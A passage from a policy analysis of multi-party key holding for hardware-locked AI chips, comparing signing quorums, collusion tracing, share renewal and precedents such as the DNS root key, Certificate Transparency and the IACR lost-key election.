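With that share, the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. If a decision needed two thirds, it would need about 15 more percentage points from its partners. The partners' protection against the United States would therefore depend heavily on which decisions required more than a simple majority, and also on who physically controlled the chips and models, which the proposal would distribute among the members.

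A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. This matters less for a shared chip key, because the holders could vote on licences without having access to one another's models. Intelsat's experience with voting is harder to apply to chip keys, because the stakes were lower. Its members ran a business together and might lose a contract if they lost a vote, while a state that lost a vote on chip rules might fall permanently behind a rival.

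### Shared seats and holders that are not states

The collective seat that Aarne and Petrie suggest would give smaller states a reason to cooperate, but its members would need their own quorum. If 20 small states share one approver's seat and 11 of them must agree before they can sign, any ten can block a rule change for the whole world, because every approver has a veto.

By Dal Bó's method, a buyer could pay 12 states $1 million each to get the seat to sign, or 11 to get it to refuse. An internal quorum of 15 would raise the price of a signature to $16 million and cut the price of a refusal to $7 million. The collective seat prevents a buyer from gaining several full votes by paying a few small states, but it hides disagreement among them. Similarly, many directors on the IMF's executive board represent a group of countries and must cast the group's votes together, even if some members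 disagree.

Aarne and Petrie think major multinationals could have enough leverage to negotiate a vote in a system that requires k of n votes. Giving a chipmaker a vote would at least make its influence visible, but would also give it a formal say in decisions about its own products. Universities or standards bodies would have less to gain from a particular licence, though many depend on industry or government funding.

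A scheme can give non-state holders less weight than states. Simmons describes multilevel schemes using the example of a bank vault that either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open. One vice-president and two tellers should also be able to open it, so the shares of the two ranks have to work together. In a chip key, two non-state holders might similarly stand in for one missing state. This would make deadlock less likely, but a great power could then try to get around a resisting state by using two weaker organisations instead.

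### Elections, rotation and appointment

Arbitrum's token holders elect its 12-member council in two cohorts of six. According to *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a sitting member of one cohort cannot stand for a seat in the other. A bloc that won every seat in one election could block an emergency upgrade, but it would be three votes short of the nine needed to sign one and would have to win again to control the council. On Steem, a bloc could win all 20 elected seats at once.

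Rotation also weakens pacts between holders, since they have less reason to trust each other when they know the pact will end. But a holder who is about to leave may care less about getting caught, and a buyer can offer them a job afterwards. The aid given to temporary members of the UN Security Council suggests that buyers adapt quickly to new holders.

L2BEAT concludes that councils resist capture when their members are elected, rotating, publicly known and technically capable. It has first-hand experience with these councils, so it is well informed but not fully neutral. It reports that no attacker has yet taken over a security council by stealing keys. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few years and includes no known campaign by a great power.

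Members who check proposals carefully take longer to act. On Arbitrum, council actions take at least 24 hours on average because members check proposals with their own tools. That delay would be acceptable for a change to the chip rules but not for urgent licences. L2BEAT recommends giving a separate party the power to make emergency pauses, which should expire automatically. Optimism's foundation has this power, and its pause expires after six months unless the council ends it sooner.

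If someone other than a key holder's own government appointed the holder, that government would find it harder to install an obedient official. An assembly of member states could elect the holders, as the International Criminal Court's members elect its judges. But the assembly's votes can be bought too, and a great power might refuse to accept a holder it had not chosen.

Letting the supervised body choose the key holders is worse. The company behind Scroll chose the members of Scroll's council, many of them independent and highly technical, and later dissolved the council on its own. The company had also kept separate powers to adjust the network. Over six days, it used them to raise two fee settings, and users paid far too much. The council was responsible for protecting users from such abuse but had no means to monitor those settings. A chipmaker that kept its own way to adjust chips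 could likewise bypass a well-chosen set of key holders.

### The people who guard the internet's root key

The longest-running group of outside key holders guards ICANN's root key for the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into network addresses. In 2008 the US government's telecommunications agency published several options for managing this key. One of them, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the key among several organisations and required some number of them to combine their fragments. The system that began in 2010 instead leaves the key with one operator, an ICANN affiliate called PTI, and has outside individuals unlock it.

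IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums. Each of two sites, both in the United States, has seven officers, and a separate group of seven people can help to recover a backup.

| | Ordinary signing | Recovery after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 7 officers at each site | 7 |
| Quorum | 3 | 5 |
| Fewest who can block | 5 | 3 |
| What each one has | Key to a deposit box containing a smartcard | Smartcards with a share of a backup key |
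| Limit on service | May have to retire after five years | None |

Three officers are not many, but they cannot sign without the operator's staff, who control the building and the equipment. The smartcards stay in the deposit boxes and, under the published policy, all have the same PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes, the separate keys and the number of people watching. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes the job as watching the procedure and unlocking an inner box.

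The holders must not have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for unpaid volunteers from a wide range of countries and cultures, who must pass a background check. But the organisation they watch chooses them, so their selection is less independent than these rules suggest.

The current list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that the geographic rule has worked fairly well. The 14 officers come from 13 countries, and the seven people with recovery shares come from six, including China and the United States. The 12 reserves are less varied, since five are from the United States and three from the Netherlands. The two sites are also located where an American court or agency could reach them, wherever the officers come from.

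Rotation has been slow. At most one officer who has served long enough to retire leaves at each ceremony, so that experienced officers remain. Eleven of the 14 have joined since 2022, but the other three have served since 2010, 2014 and 2015. All three belong to the western site, where three officers are enough for a quorum.

Relying on people who must travel also has a drawback. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that officers had to attend remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic and that normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022. In April 2020, IANA changed its policy to provide for extra signatures made further in advance, which the operator would store and release when needed. Such a reserve keeps the system running, but it could also let the operator carry on for a time without the officers' consent. Chip key holders could likewise sign extensions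 of the rules in advance, but not Petrie's licences, because each of those must respond to a fresh random number.

The root key is a good precedent for how to arrange the ceremonies but a weak one for how holders behave under pressure. Its policy allows the key to sign little besides the root's own set of keys, so officers have almost nothing to decide. Each officer usually attends one or two ceremonies a year. That schedule would suit quarterly rule changes, but people in a guarded room could not approve thousands of licences a day one by one.

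### Individuals or states

An individual can refuse an order on grounds of conscience or professional pride, as the ICC's judges have refused to give in to sanctions. Individuals can also come from rival countries without involving their governments. A Russian officer helped guard the root key from 2010 to 2023, and a Chinese engineer has held a recovery share since 2010.

But individuals can die or come under pressure. Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher with a recovery share, died in 2021, and his successor took over in 2022. In the meantime, the other six holders could still have provided the five shares needed. A government can also arrest a holder, dismiss one it employs or threaten a holder's family, and a bribe only has to tempt one person.

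A state that holds a key can replace a representative who dies or can't travel, and it can guard its equipment, investigate threats and retaliate. But it votes according to its own interests, which may have little to do with the scheme's purpose. A change of government can also reverse its policy overnight, while an individual key holder with a fixed term might stay.

Several representatives of the same state should count as one key holder unless something protects them from their government, because Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as one.

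Even then, it matters how many of the state's officials must sign. Suppose a government orders its officials to sign something improper, and each independently has a 25% chance of refusing. With a single official, the order fails 25% of the time. If two of three officials must sign, it fails only when at least two refuse, which happens 16% of the time. If all three must sign, it fails 58% of the time, but one official who is ill or bribed can also block a legitimate signature.

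These figures are for a government that cannot replace a key holder who refuses. A fixed term, a salary from an international body and residence abroad would all slow replacement. The government could still recall its citizens or prosecute them at home, and it would have good reason to nominate people unlikely to refuse.

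## Detecting collusion and taking keys back

Choosing holders carefully makes misuse less likely, but some group can always reach the quorum. When a group does, the other holders have to find out who signed and stop them from signing again.

### Seeing who signed

Unlike a multisignature, an ordinary threshold signature doesn't show who signed. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, define an accountable threshold signature as one that lets anyone work out who signed and that no group can use to frame somebody else. Suppose any five of nine holders can sign. The signers' identities have to follow from their keys, because if they were only listed in the message, five colluding holders could list a different group of five. There are 126 possible groups, so the signature must carry at least seven bits to identify the one that signed.

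Signatures that publicly identify the signers also help a buyer confirm a bribed vote. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. The signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted text contains a valid signature without revealing it. The public learns neither the signers nor the quorum, but a designated tracer can use the decryption key to identify the signers if something goes wrong.

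For nine holders, the simpler of the two efficient versions needs 36 numbers of about 32 bytes each, or over a kilobyte, compared with 64 bytes for an ordinary Schnorr signature. A flexHEG guarantee processor could probably check that easily, but Petrie's tiny security blocks probably could not.

The tracer is the scheme's weak point. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that the scheme is centralised and relies on an honest tracer and an honest combiner, the party that assembles the signature. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds that nothing restrains the tracer, and proposes that witnesses observe each tracing. Boneh and Komlo mention that several parties could share the tracing key, but the holders of a chip key would have to choose carefully how many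 of them are needed to trace. If five of nine holders collude, only four remain to trace them, so tracing must require no more than four. In general, with n holders and a signing quorum of t, tracing must require no more than n − t. If the signing quorum were seven of nine, any two holders would have to be able to trace, and those two could also expose every honest vote.

Tracing identifies a key, not the person who gave the order. In the Ronin theft, an accountable signature would have pointed to Axie DAO, even though it was thieves who had used the DAO's forgotten permission.

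### Catching a holder who sells its share

A holder could also sell its share of the key. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a collector who advertises to buy shares for $100 each. Each seller runs its share through a function the collector designed to remove anything incriminating and hands over the output. A "reconstruction box" later combines these outputs into the secret. With Shamir's method the sellers are safe, because the dealer who distributed the shares knows all of them and could have fabricated the evidence, so no court could rely on it.

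Goyal and colleagues therefore build each share from two parts. Only the holder knows the first part, so the dealer cannot frame an honest holder. The second carries a piece of a secret that only the dealer knows, which lets the dealer trace a sale and produce evidence that a judge can check. To do this, the dealer needs both the box and the material that the sellers submitted, which might come from a police raid or from a collector who was the dealer's own agent. Boneh, Partap and Rotem later proposed a model in which the box alone is enough. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extended that model from plain quorums to any list of permitted groups, which would include the compartmented rules that rival blocs might prefer.

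The guarantee has large gaps. It offers no protection once t holders collude, because they can rebuild the key without a collector. Goyal and colleagues leave for future work the case where the sellers and the collector run a joint computation that outputs only the secret. They also warn that when holders compute something together, the intermediate values must be traceable too, or holders will sell those instead. In a threshold signature, for example, a holder could sell its share of the one-time random number, and the buyer could use it to work out the holder's key share.

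Traceable sharing has two further problems when used for chip keys. It assumes a dealer, but rival states would probably want to generate the key jointly so that nobody deals out the shares. And a smuggler who wants licences doesn't need anyone's share, because corrupt holders can sign on request. Traceable sharing may deter an official from selling a copy of a share, but it offers little protection against a government.

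### Signing two sets of rules

Double signing leaves better evidence, though that evidence may be hard to find. Suppose three flexHEG approvers, A, B and C, must all sign new rules, and any two can extend the old ones. The old rules expire on 31 March. In February all three sign stricter rules, and C installs them. A and B then secretly extend the old rules to 30 June and keep using them in some of their own data centres. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the chips there cannot detect that the stricter rules exist.

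Requiring more signatures for an extension forces more approvers to cheat. With five approvers, three must sign twice if the extension quorum is three, and four must if it is four. But with a quorum of four, any two approvers can refuse an extension and hold everyone's chips hostage. A larger quorum also doesn't distinguish cheating from bad timing. Approvers might honestly extend the old rules while talks are stuck, then reach agreement a week later, and the old and new files would both be valid. Extensions of two weeks instead of three months would limit the overlap.

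Chips can also use remote attestation, which means sending a message, signed with a key inside the device, that reports which firmware they are running. This works only if the chip blocks rollback, since otherwise an owner could install the new firmware, report it and then go back to the old version. It also covers only chips that somebody can query, so it misses any that a state has falsely reported as lost.

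A state can gain time by installing the new rules late, without signing anything twice. The old firmware in the example works until the end of March whatever happens in February. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that each operating licence could specify the oldest firmware version it covers. A chip with older firmware would stop, so the delay could last only as long as a licence. But if any one state can sign licences, a cheating state can license its own chips for the old version.

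Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy is the signing device that would reject conflicting updates and number everything it signed. They leave the details to further research. Petrie recommends backing up the keys, but a second device started from a backup might have no record of what the first has signed. The approvers would need a way to transfer the count along with the key.

Numbering could still help if the device allowed a secret signature. If an approver's published signatures carried the numbers 41, 42 and 44, the others could ask for number 43. But they would notice the gap only when number 44 appeared, so with quarterly updates a state could use the old rules for up to three months first. Proving that an approver did not sign something is harder than proving that it did, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it would probably take hardware-backed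 evidence from every device that contains the key.

### Public logs of signatures

The web has a working system for exposing signatures that someone wants to hide. A browser accepts a website as genuine if a company on its list of certificate authorities has signed a certificate for it. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into one such authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them covered Google's sites, and eavesdroppers used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not warn the public. The break-in became public in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. Chrome gave the warning because DigiNotar was not on its separate list of authorities that could sign for Google.

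Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency partly in response. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to publish the certificate, normally within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

A log computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry, combines these fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry would change that final fingerprint, so the log is difficult to alter secretly. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints.

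FlexHEG chips could likewise refuse any rule change or extension that was not in a public log. A and B would then have to publish their extension or give it up. The chip should demand proof that the log already contains the entry, and not just a receipt. If A ran the log, it could issue a receipt and never publish the entry, and nobody outside the secret data centre would see the receipt. The chip should also require signatures from witnesses in rival blocs on the log's final fingerprint. The witnesses would need a quorum of their own, since otherwise any one of them could block every update by refusing to sign.

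Logging licences would be harder. On Petrie's assumptions, a million chips would need about two billion licences a day. Combining the licences each chip receives in a round into a single fingerprint would cut the log to two million entries a day, which is manageable. But the entries would reveal roughly how many chips were running, even if they hid the owners' names, and some governments would consider that a military secret.

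Publication also exposes only the entries that people can recognise as wrong. Google can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, but a licence for a data centre that is secretly training a forbidden model would look like any other entry.

### Renewing the shares

Once the holders have identified a cheat, they can try to make its share useless. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how to renew shares without changing the key, originally as a defence against thieves. A thief who steals one share a week from a 5-of-9 scheme has the key after five weeks. If the holders renew their shares every week, the thief must steal five in the same week.

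In the straight-line example, the secret was 7 and the holders had shares of 10, 13 and 16 from the line 7 + 3x. To renew their shares, they add a random line that passes through zero, such as 2x, so the shares become 12, 17 and 22. The new line, 7 + 5x, still meets the axis at the secret, 7. A thief with the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would draw a line through 10 and 17 and get 3 instead. In practice, each holder contributes part of the added line, so nobody knows all of it.

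Holders can also move the key to a different group. *Pivot* (2026) describes a protocol in which each member of an old quorum divides its weighted share among the new holders, who add up the pieces they receive. The number of holders and the quorum can change, while the public key stays the same. Each old holder must prove that it divided its real share, because a false one would change the key.

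This allows the others to expel a holder without its help, as long as they still form a quorum. Five loyal holders in a 5-of-9 scheme can replace the other four, but in a 7-of-9 scheme, three colluding holders can prevent their own removal. A dishonest quorum can use the same procedure. Five colluders in the 5-of-9 scheme could move the key to themselves as a 3-of-5 scheme, and would then keep control even if two of them later changed their minds.

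Renewal does not cancel the old shares, so in the example, 10 and 13 still give 7. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares*, a guide to one kind of threshold signature, describes a 2-of-3 group in which Alice and Bob replace Eve with Carol. Eve's old share is useless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs, but if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign. Any t people who kept their shares from the same period can do this, whether or not they are still in the group. Boneh and colleagues explain that the problem is inherent in keeping the same public key, because whoever checks a signature can't tell which period it comes from.

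Suppose that nine holders renew their shares every quarter for five years, and that each time, each holder has an independent 10% chance of failing to destroy the old share. The chance that five old shares from the same quarter survive is about 1.8%. A greater danger is that holders keep old shares deliberately. A government that decided to do so would probably keep all of them, and inspectors could hardly prove that no copy existed. Renewal therefore protects much better against thieves than against former holders.

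### Keys in the silicon and keys in firmware

Old shares matter most in a chip like Petrie's, because its public key is wired in and can never be changed to shut out an old quorum. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, which would limit the damage. If chips lasted five years and each year's batch had its own key, an old quorum for one batch could unlock about a fifth of the chips in use. A holder expelled this year would have no share in next year's key.

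A wired-in multisignature is worse in this respect. Boneh and colleagues point out that its holders can't renew their keys without changing the public keys. An expelled holder's signature would therefore remain valid for as long as any of the chips worked.

One proposed scheme both identifies signers and allows renewal. All n holders share one permanent key, and in each period they use it to approve a new accountable key for everyday signing. Old everyday keys would still work, but a chip with a reliable clock could reject them if the holders gave each an expiry date. Former holders would then need all n old shares of the permanent key from a single period to approve a new everyday key, instead of just t. But any one holder could let every chip lock by refusing to approve the next everyday key, and the others could not expel a holder without its cooperation.

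FlexHEG puts the rule for accepting updates in the firmware, so the set of keyholders isn't fixed in hardware. An update can change who may approve later updates and how many must sign, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This makes it possible to remove a keyholder, at least on chips that install the update, but it also gives attackers a new target, the power to change the approval rule.

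| Design | How the others remove a holder | What old keys can still do | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired-in list of separate keys | They cannot, except on new chips | Count towards the quorum for the chip's whole life | Nobody can change the list |
| Wired-in single key with renewed shares | A quorum issues new shares | Sign, if t old shares from one period survive | A quorum, by moving the key to itself |
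| List of keys in updatable firmware | Enough approvers sign a new list | Nothing on updated chips | Whoever can sign a new list |

If five of seven approvers could change the list, they could remove the other two and lower the quorum to one. A brief alliance or a single round of bribery could then give one state permanent control. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let a cheating approver veto its own removal. Designers could put limits, such as a minimum of five approvers and a quorum of at least four, into a part of the firmware that no update can change, but then they could not repair a flaw in that part later.

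### How browsers removed DigiNotar and Symantec

Certificate authorities have no say in whether browsers trust them. Within about a week of the public report, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft had withdrawn trust from DigiNotar. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its services and needed time to replace them, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011.

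Symantec was much harder to remove, because it was one of the largest authorities. In 2015 Google found in the Certificate Transparency logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. Symantec said it was a test, but further searches turned up many more such certificates. In March 2017 Google's engineers proposed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, saying that at least 30,000 were in doubt. Symantec called this number exaggerated and admitted to 127. It sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018. Mozilla postponed the same step in Firefox because more than 1% of the top million websites had still not replaced theirs.

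Both removals worked because the browser makers could act without the authority's consent, and because websites could get a certificate from another authority, often within hours. The logs provided evidence against Symantec, but removing it required the browser makers to act. Even with these advantages, the removal took 19 months from the first proposal. Google had a conflict of interest because it had recently set up its own certificate authority, but other browser makers reached their own decisions, which made it harder to dismiss the removal as an attack on a rival.

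### Who could act for chips

The company that designs the chip is the nearest equivalent of a browser maker. If the keys were updatable, it could send out a new list of holders, but only if the chips accepted its signature without the old holders' consent. That would give it the privileged key described earlier. If the keys were wired in, it could change them only in the next generation of chips. Several browser makers compete, but one company has most of the market for AI chips, so nobody could check its judgement against a rival's.

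States where the chips are located can cut off a data centre's electricity, send in inspectors or seize the hardware without needing any key. If a corrupt quorum licensed a dangerous project, the state hosting its chips could stop it. Host states could also make a public log effective by refusing power to any large data centre whose chips could not prove that their rules were recorded in the log.

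This power doesn't help if the holders wrongly refuse to renew licences, because the host state can't switch the chips back on. It might try to defeat the locks, but Petrie's design is meant to make that slow and expensive even for a government. Chip owners in that position need another authority to turn to, as websites had.

A standby quorum with different members could provide one, but if it could sign at any time, a dishonest owner would have two groups to bribe instead of one. The chip could accept the standby's signature only after, say, 30 days without a valid one from the main quorum. An owner could still reach the standby by ignoring the main quorum's signatures for 30 days, so the standby should be able to extend only existing rules or a baseline ruleset. The delay would suit flexHEG, which has a clock, better than Petrie's design, which measures operations instead of time.

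Host states are least useful when they are the ones cheating. Neither A nor B would cut off its own secret data centre, and C could not send police there. C could publish its evidence, leave the agreement or persuade suppliers to withhold new chips, but none of these would stop the chips already running.

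## Which quorums withstand which pressures

Detecting a wrongful licence and expelling its signers may come too late if a dangerous project has already finished. Much therefore depends on how many signatures the designer requires at the outset. One way to compare quorums is by their expected loss:

L = p<sub>s</sub>H<sub>s</sub> + p<sub>b</sub>H<sub>b</sub>

where p<sub>s</sub> is the chance of a wrongful signature, H<sub>s</sub> is the harm it would do, and p<sub>b</sub> and H<sub>b</sub> are the same for a wrongful block.

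### Weighing a wrongful signature against a wrongful block

Nine holders again form three blocs of three, and each bloc has a 10% chance of falling during the life of a chip. Only the number of blocs needed for a quorum matters, so the nine possible quorums reduce to three cases.

| Signatures needed | Blocs needed to sign | Wrongful signing | Blocs needed to block | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
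| 1 to 3 | 1 | 27.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |

Raising the quorum from five to seven lowers the risk of wrongful signing by 2.7 percentage points and raises the risk of wrongful blocking by 24.3 points. Since 24.3 is nine times 2.7, a quorum of seven is better only if a wrongful signature is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block would cost $10 billion, for example, a wrongful signature would have to cost more than $90 billion. A licence for a smuggler's small cluster probably wouldn't do that much damage, but a licence to train a catastrophic system could do far more.

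By the same arithmetic, a quorum of three or fewer is better than five only if a wrongful block is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful signature. Between those extremes, five is safest. With a quorum of five, a fallen bloc would need two more holders to either sign or block. With four, it would need only one more to sign, and with six, only one more to block.

The break-even point depends on how reliable the blocs are. If each falls with probability p, it is

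(1 − p) / p

If each bloc's chance of falling, p, is 20%, a quorum of seven is better once a wrongful signature is more than four times as harmful as a wrongful block. If p is 5%, the signature must be more than 19 times as harmful. More reliable blocs therefore weaken the case for a high quorum. Halving p cuts the chance that two blocs fall together to about a quarter, so five signatures already protect well, but it only roughly halves the chance that a single bloc blocks.

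These figures assume that a bloc is as likely to refuse wrongly as to sign wrongly. Refusing wrongly is easier to excuse, so it may happen more often. If each bloc had a 20% chance of refusing wrongly and still a 10% chance of signing wrongly, the break-even point would rise from 9 to about 14.

### The cost of reaching agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a similar balance in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. If few have to agree, each member risks harm from decisions made by the others (an "external cost"). If many have to agree, bargaining takes more time and effort. The best rule for a member minimises the sum of the two costs, and nothing in the argument favours a simple majority.

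Bargaining costs rise steeply as the required quorum nears unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a majority is enough, the others can replace a member who demands too much, but when everyone must agree, each member can hold out for most of the gains. They give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Winning over four fifths of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them.

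If a chip key needs seven of nine signatures, any three holders acting together can block its use, but two cannot. Bargaining under this quorum can therefore be as hard as bargaining under unanimity, even though the quorum looks more flexible.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits rule changes better than operating licences. They argue that unanimity reduces external costs to zero, because each member can refuse any action that would harm it. But if chips lock by default, refusing a licence harms other people, so unanimity doesn't remove those costs.

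Buchanan and Tullock also assume that members don't know which side they will be on in later disputes, so each has reason to choose a rule that works well for the average member. They accept that this fails when a group has predictable, permanent coalitions and one coalition already has the advantage. The leading AI states would know roughly where they stood. A state far ahead in AI might worry most about others blocking its chips and prefer five signatures, while a state far behind might worry most about secret exemptions and prefer seven. The states would therefore have to bargain over the quorum.

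A badly chosen quorum can also be worse than no scheme. Suppose a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful signature does 10, and chips without a lock would cause an expected loss of 1. The expected loss is then 2.7 with a quorum of three, 0.31 with five and 0.28 with seven. This assumes that a wrongful signature can do harm that would not occur without the scheme, for instance by shutting down a rival's chips.

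### Five designs under five pressures

The table compares five designs for nine holders in three blocs, with chips that lock by default. The vote buyer pays one more holder than necessary, at the prices in the earlier example, where a harmful decision costs each holder $1 billion. The great power directs the three holders in its own bloc and can coerce one in each of the other two, for five in all.

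| Pressure | Any 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 3 in every bloc | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding bloc (three holders) | Can sign, because one member is enough | Can do neither, because it needs two more holders | Can block, because three refusals are enough | Can block, because two of its members are enough | Can block, because one refusal is enough |
| Vote buyer | Can sign for $2 million by paying two holders; blocking costs about $9 billion because all nine must refuse | Can do either for $6 million by paying six holders | Can block for $4 million by paying four, or sign for $8 million by paying eight | Can block for $3 million by paying one bloc, or sign for $9 million by paying all three | Can block for $2 million by paying two; signing costs about $9 billion because every signature is decisive |
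| Coercing great power (five holders) | Can sign alone, but can't make all nine refuse | Can do both, because it has five holders | Can block, but is two signatures short | Can block with its own bloc, but is one signature short in each of the others | Can block alone, but is four signatures short |
| Captured holder | Can sign alone | Can do neither, because it needs four more holders | Can do neither, because it needs two more to block | Can do neither, but needs only one more from its bloc to block | Can block alone |
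| Lost key | Eight holders can still sign | The rest can sign, but four refusals now block | The rest can sign, but two refusals now block | The rest can sign, but either remaining member of that bloc can block | Nobody can sign |

Five of nine is the only design that prevents a colluding bloc, a captured holder or a lost key from causing a wrongful signature or a block. It fails against the great power, which can direct five holders and can therefore both sign and block. If it could direct only four, it could do neither. A higher quorum stops the great power from signing but not from blocking, and no plain quorum of nine can prevent both.

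Requiring two signatures from each bloc is somewhat stronger against the same great power than requiring any seven of nine. The great power is two signatures short under either rule, but under seven of nine it can get both from whichever bloc is weaker. The drawback of the bloc rule is that any two members of the same bloc can block an action, whereas blocking under seven of nine takes three holders.

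Under every quorum in the table, a vote buyer can cheaply bribe holders either to sign or to block signing, and the quorum only determines which. Protection against bribery therefore has to come mainly from secret votes, penalties for taking bribes, or holders with more to lose.

### When one of three keys is lost

In the autumn of 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to contribute, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or learn the outcome.

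Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares, but the third had lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", cancelled the election and scheduled another for 21 November to 20 December. The trustee resigned. For the new election, the association adopted a quorum of two out of three and promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

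heise online's *WTF* describes the change as slightly weakening security. Any two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent, as readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out. One of them proposed three out of five instead.

Requiring three out of five trustees would have been safer than requiring two out of three. Suppose each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing the key and a 1% chance of joining a plot. With three out of three, there is a 3% chance that lost keys prevent the votes from being counted and a 0.0001% chance of successful collusion. With two out of three, each chance is about 0.03%. With three out of five, each is about 0.001%, and two trustees can't collude successfully without a third. The drawback is having to find two more people who can be trusted with a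 key.

The IACR case is good evidence that unanimity can fail by accident even when the people in charge understand the technology unusually well. The IACR's members could vote again a week later with new keys, but chips with a wired-in public key would stop permanently if too few holders still had their shares. States would probably keep encrypted backups, as Petrie recommends, though each backup would give thieves another target.

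Helios's public page showed that one trustee's contribution was missing, but it couldn't show whether the trustee had really lost the key. A state that wanted to stop the chips without taking the blame could likewise claim to have lost its key.

### Separate quorums for separate acts

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions. They expect people to demand near unanimity before a group can take away established property rights, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. The holders of a chip key could similarly require more signatures for some acts than for others, if the chips had a separate key for each kind of act or could count the signatures themselves.

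A low quorum is easiest to justify for renewing existing rules, because a wrongful renewal keeps the old rules for another quarter, while a wrongful refusal could stop every governed chip. But if fewer than five of the nine holders could renew, two groups with no member in common could approve conflicting rules. With a quorum of five, any two groups must share a member, so a conflict would require someone to sign both sets of rules.

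New restrictions can reasonably require more signatures, provided that the old rules continue if a proposal fails, because a hostile restriction could deprive a state of computing power for years. The main objection is that a bloc profiting from a security flaw could block the fix. To prevent this, a designer could let five holders impose an emergency restriction for 30 days and require seven to make it permanent. The emergency update would have to contain the old rules and return to them automatically, because a chip that blocks rollback couldn't reinstall the earlier version. The design would also have to limit repeats, or five holders could impose one 30-day restriction after another.

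Emergency restrictions should also apply to everyone's chips. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people can accept a lower threshold for general measures than for discriminatory ones, because general measures leave less room to harm a particular person. By that reasoning, disabling one user's chips should need a higher quorum than restricting everyone's.

If chips lock by default, the designer can't set the number of refusals needed to stop a user's chips separately from the number of approvals needed to issue a licence. If any t of nine holders can issue a licence, any 10 − t can block it. Requiring seven refusals therefore means letting any three holders issue a licence, so a bloc of three could license a dangerous project by itself.

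Separate licences for ordinary computing and for especially dangerous work would ease this conflict. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might need a licence for a very large training run, granted after an audit. Three of nine holders could then be enough to keep ordinary computing running, while a large training run would need seven. One bloc could still delay a rival's training run, but it couldn't cut off the computing that the rival's hospitals rely on.

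The chip would have to detect the dangerous work, which is difficult. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could split a large system into several smaller neural networks. A chip training one of these might have no straightforward way to detect that the network was part of a larger system.

Changing the membership should need at least as many signatures as any other act, since whoever can change it can bypass every other quorum. To stop a dishonest bloc from protecting its members, the rules could exclude the accused holder's bloc from the vote, require five of the six holders in the other two blocs to agree, and let the excluded bloc choose the replacement. The two voting blocs could then remove a cheat without gaining a seat. They could still harass the third bloc by repeatedly expelling its holders, so each expulsion might need published evidence.

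The strongest argument against separate quorums is that holders can use one power to get around the limits on another. Five holders who can't reach the seven signatures needed for a restriction could refuse every renewal until the others agree to it. In practice, five determined holders would be enough to impose the restriction. Separate quorums are therefore much more useful if a refused renewal does limited damage.

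### Longer licences

A longer licence reduces that damage because a chip can keep working for longer without a new signature. Suppose expiry dates are spread evenly and a coalition refuses all renewals for 30 days. With weekly licences, the average chip loses 26.5 days of work. With 90-day licences it loses five days, because only a third of the chips stop, and those stop for 15 days on average. With one-year licences it loses just over one day.

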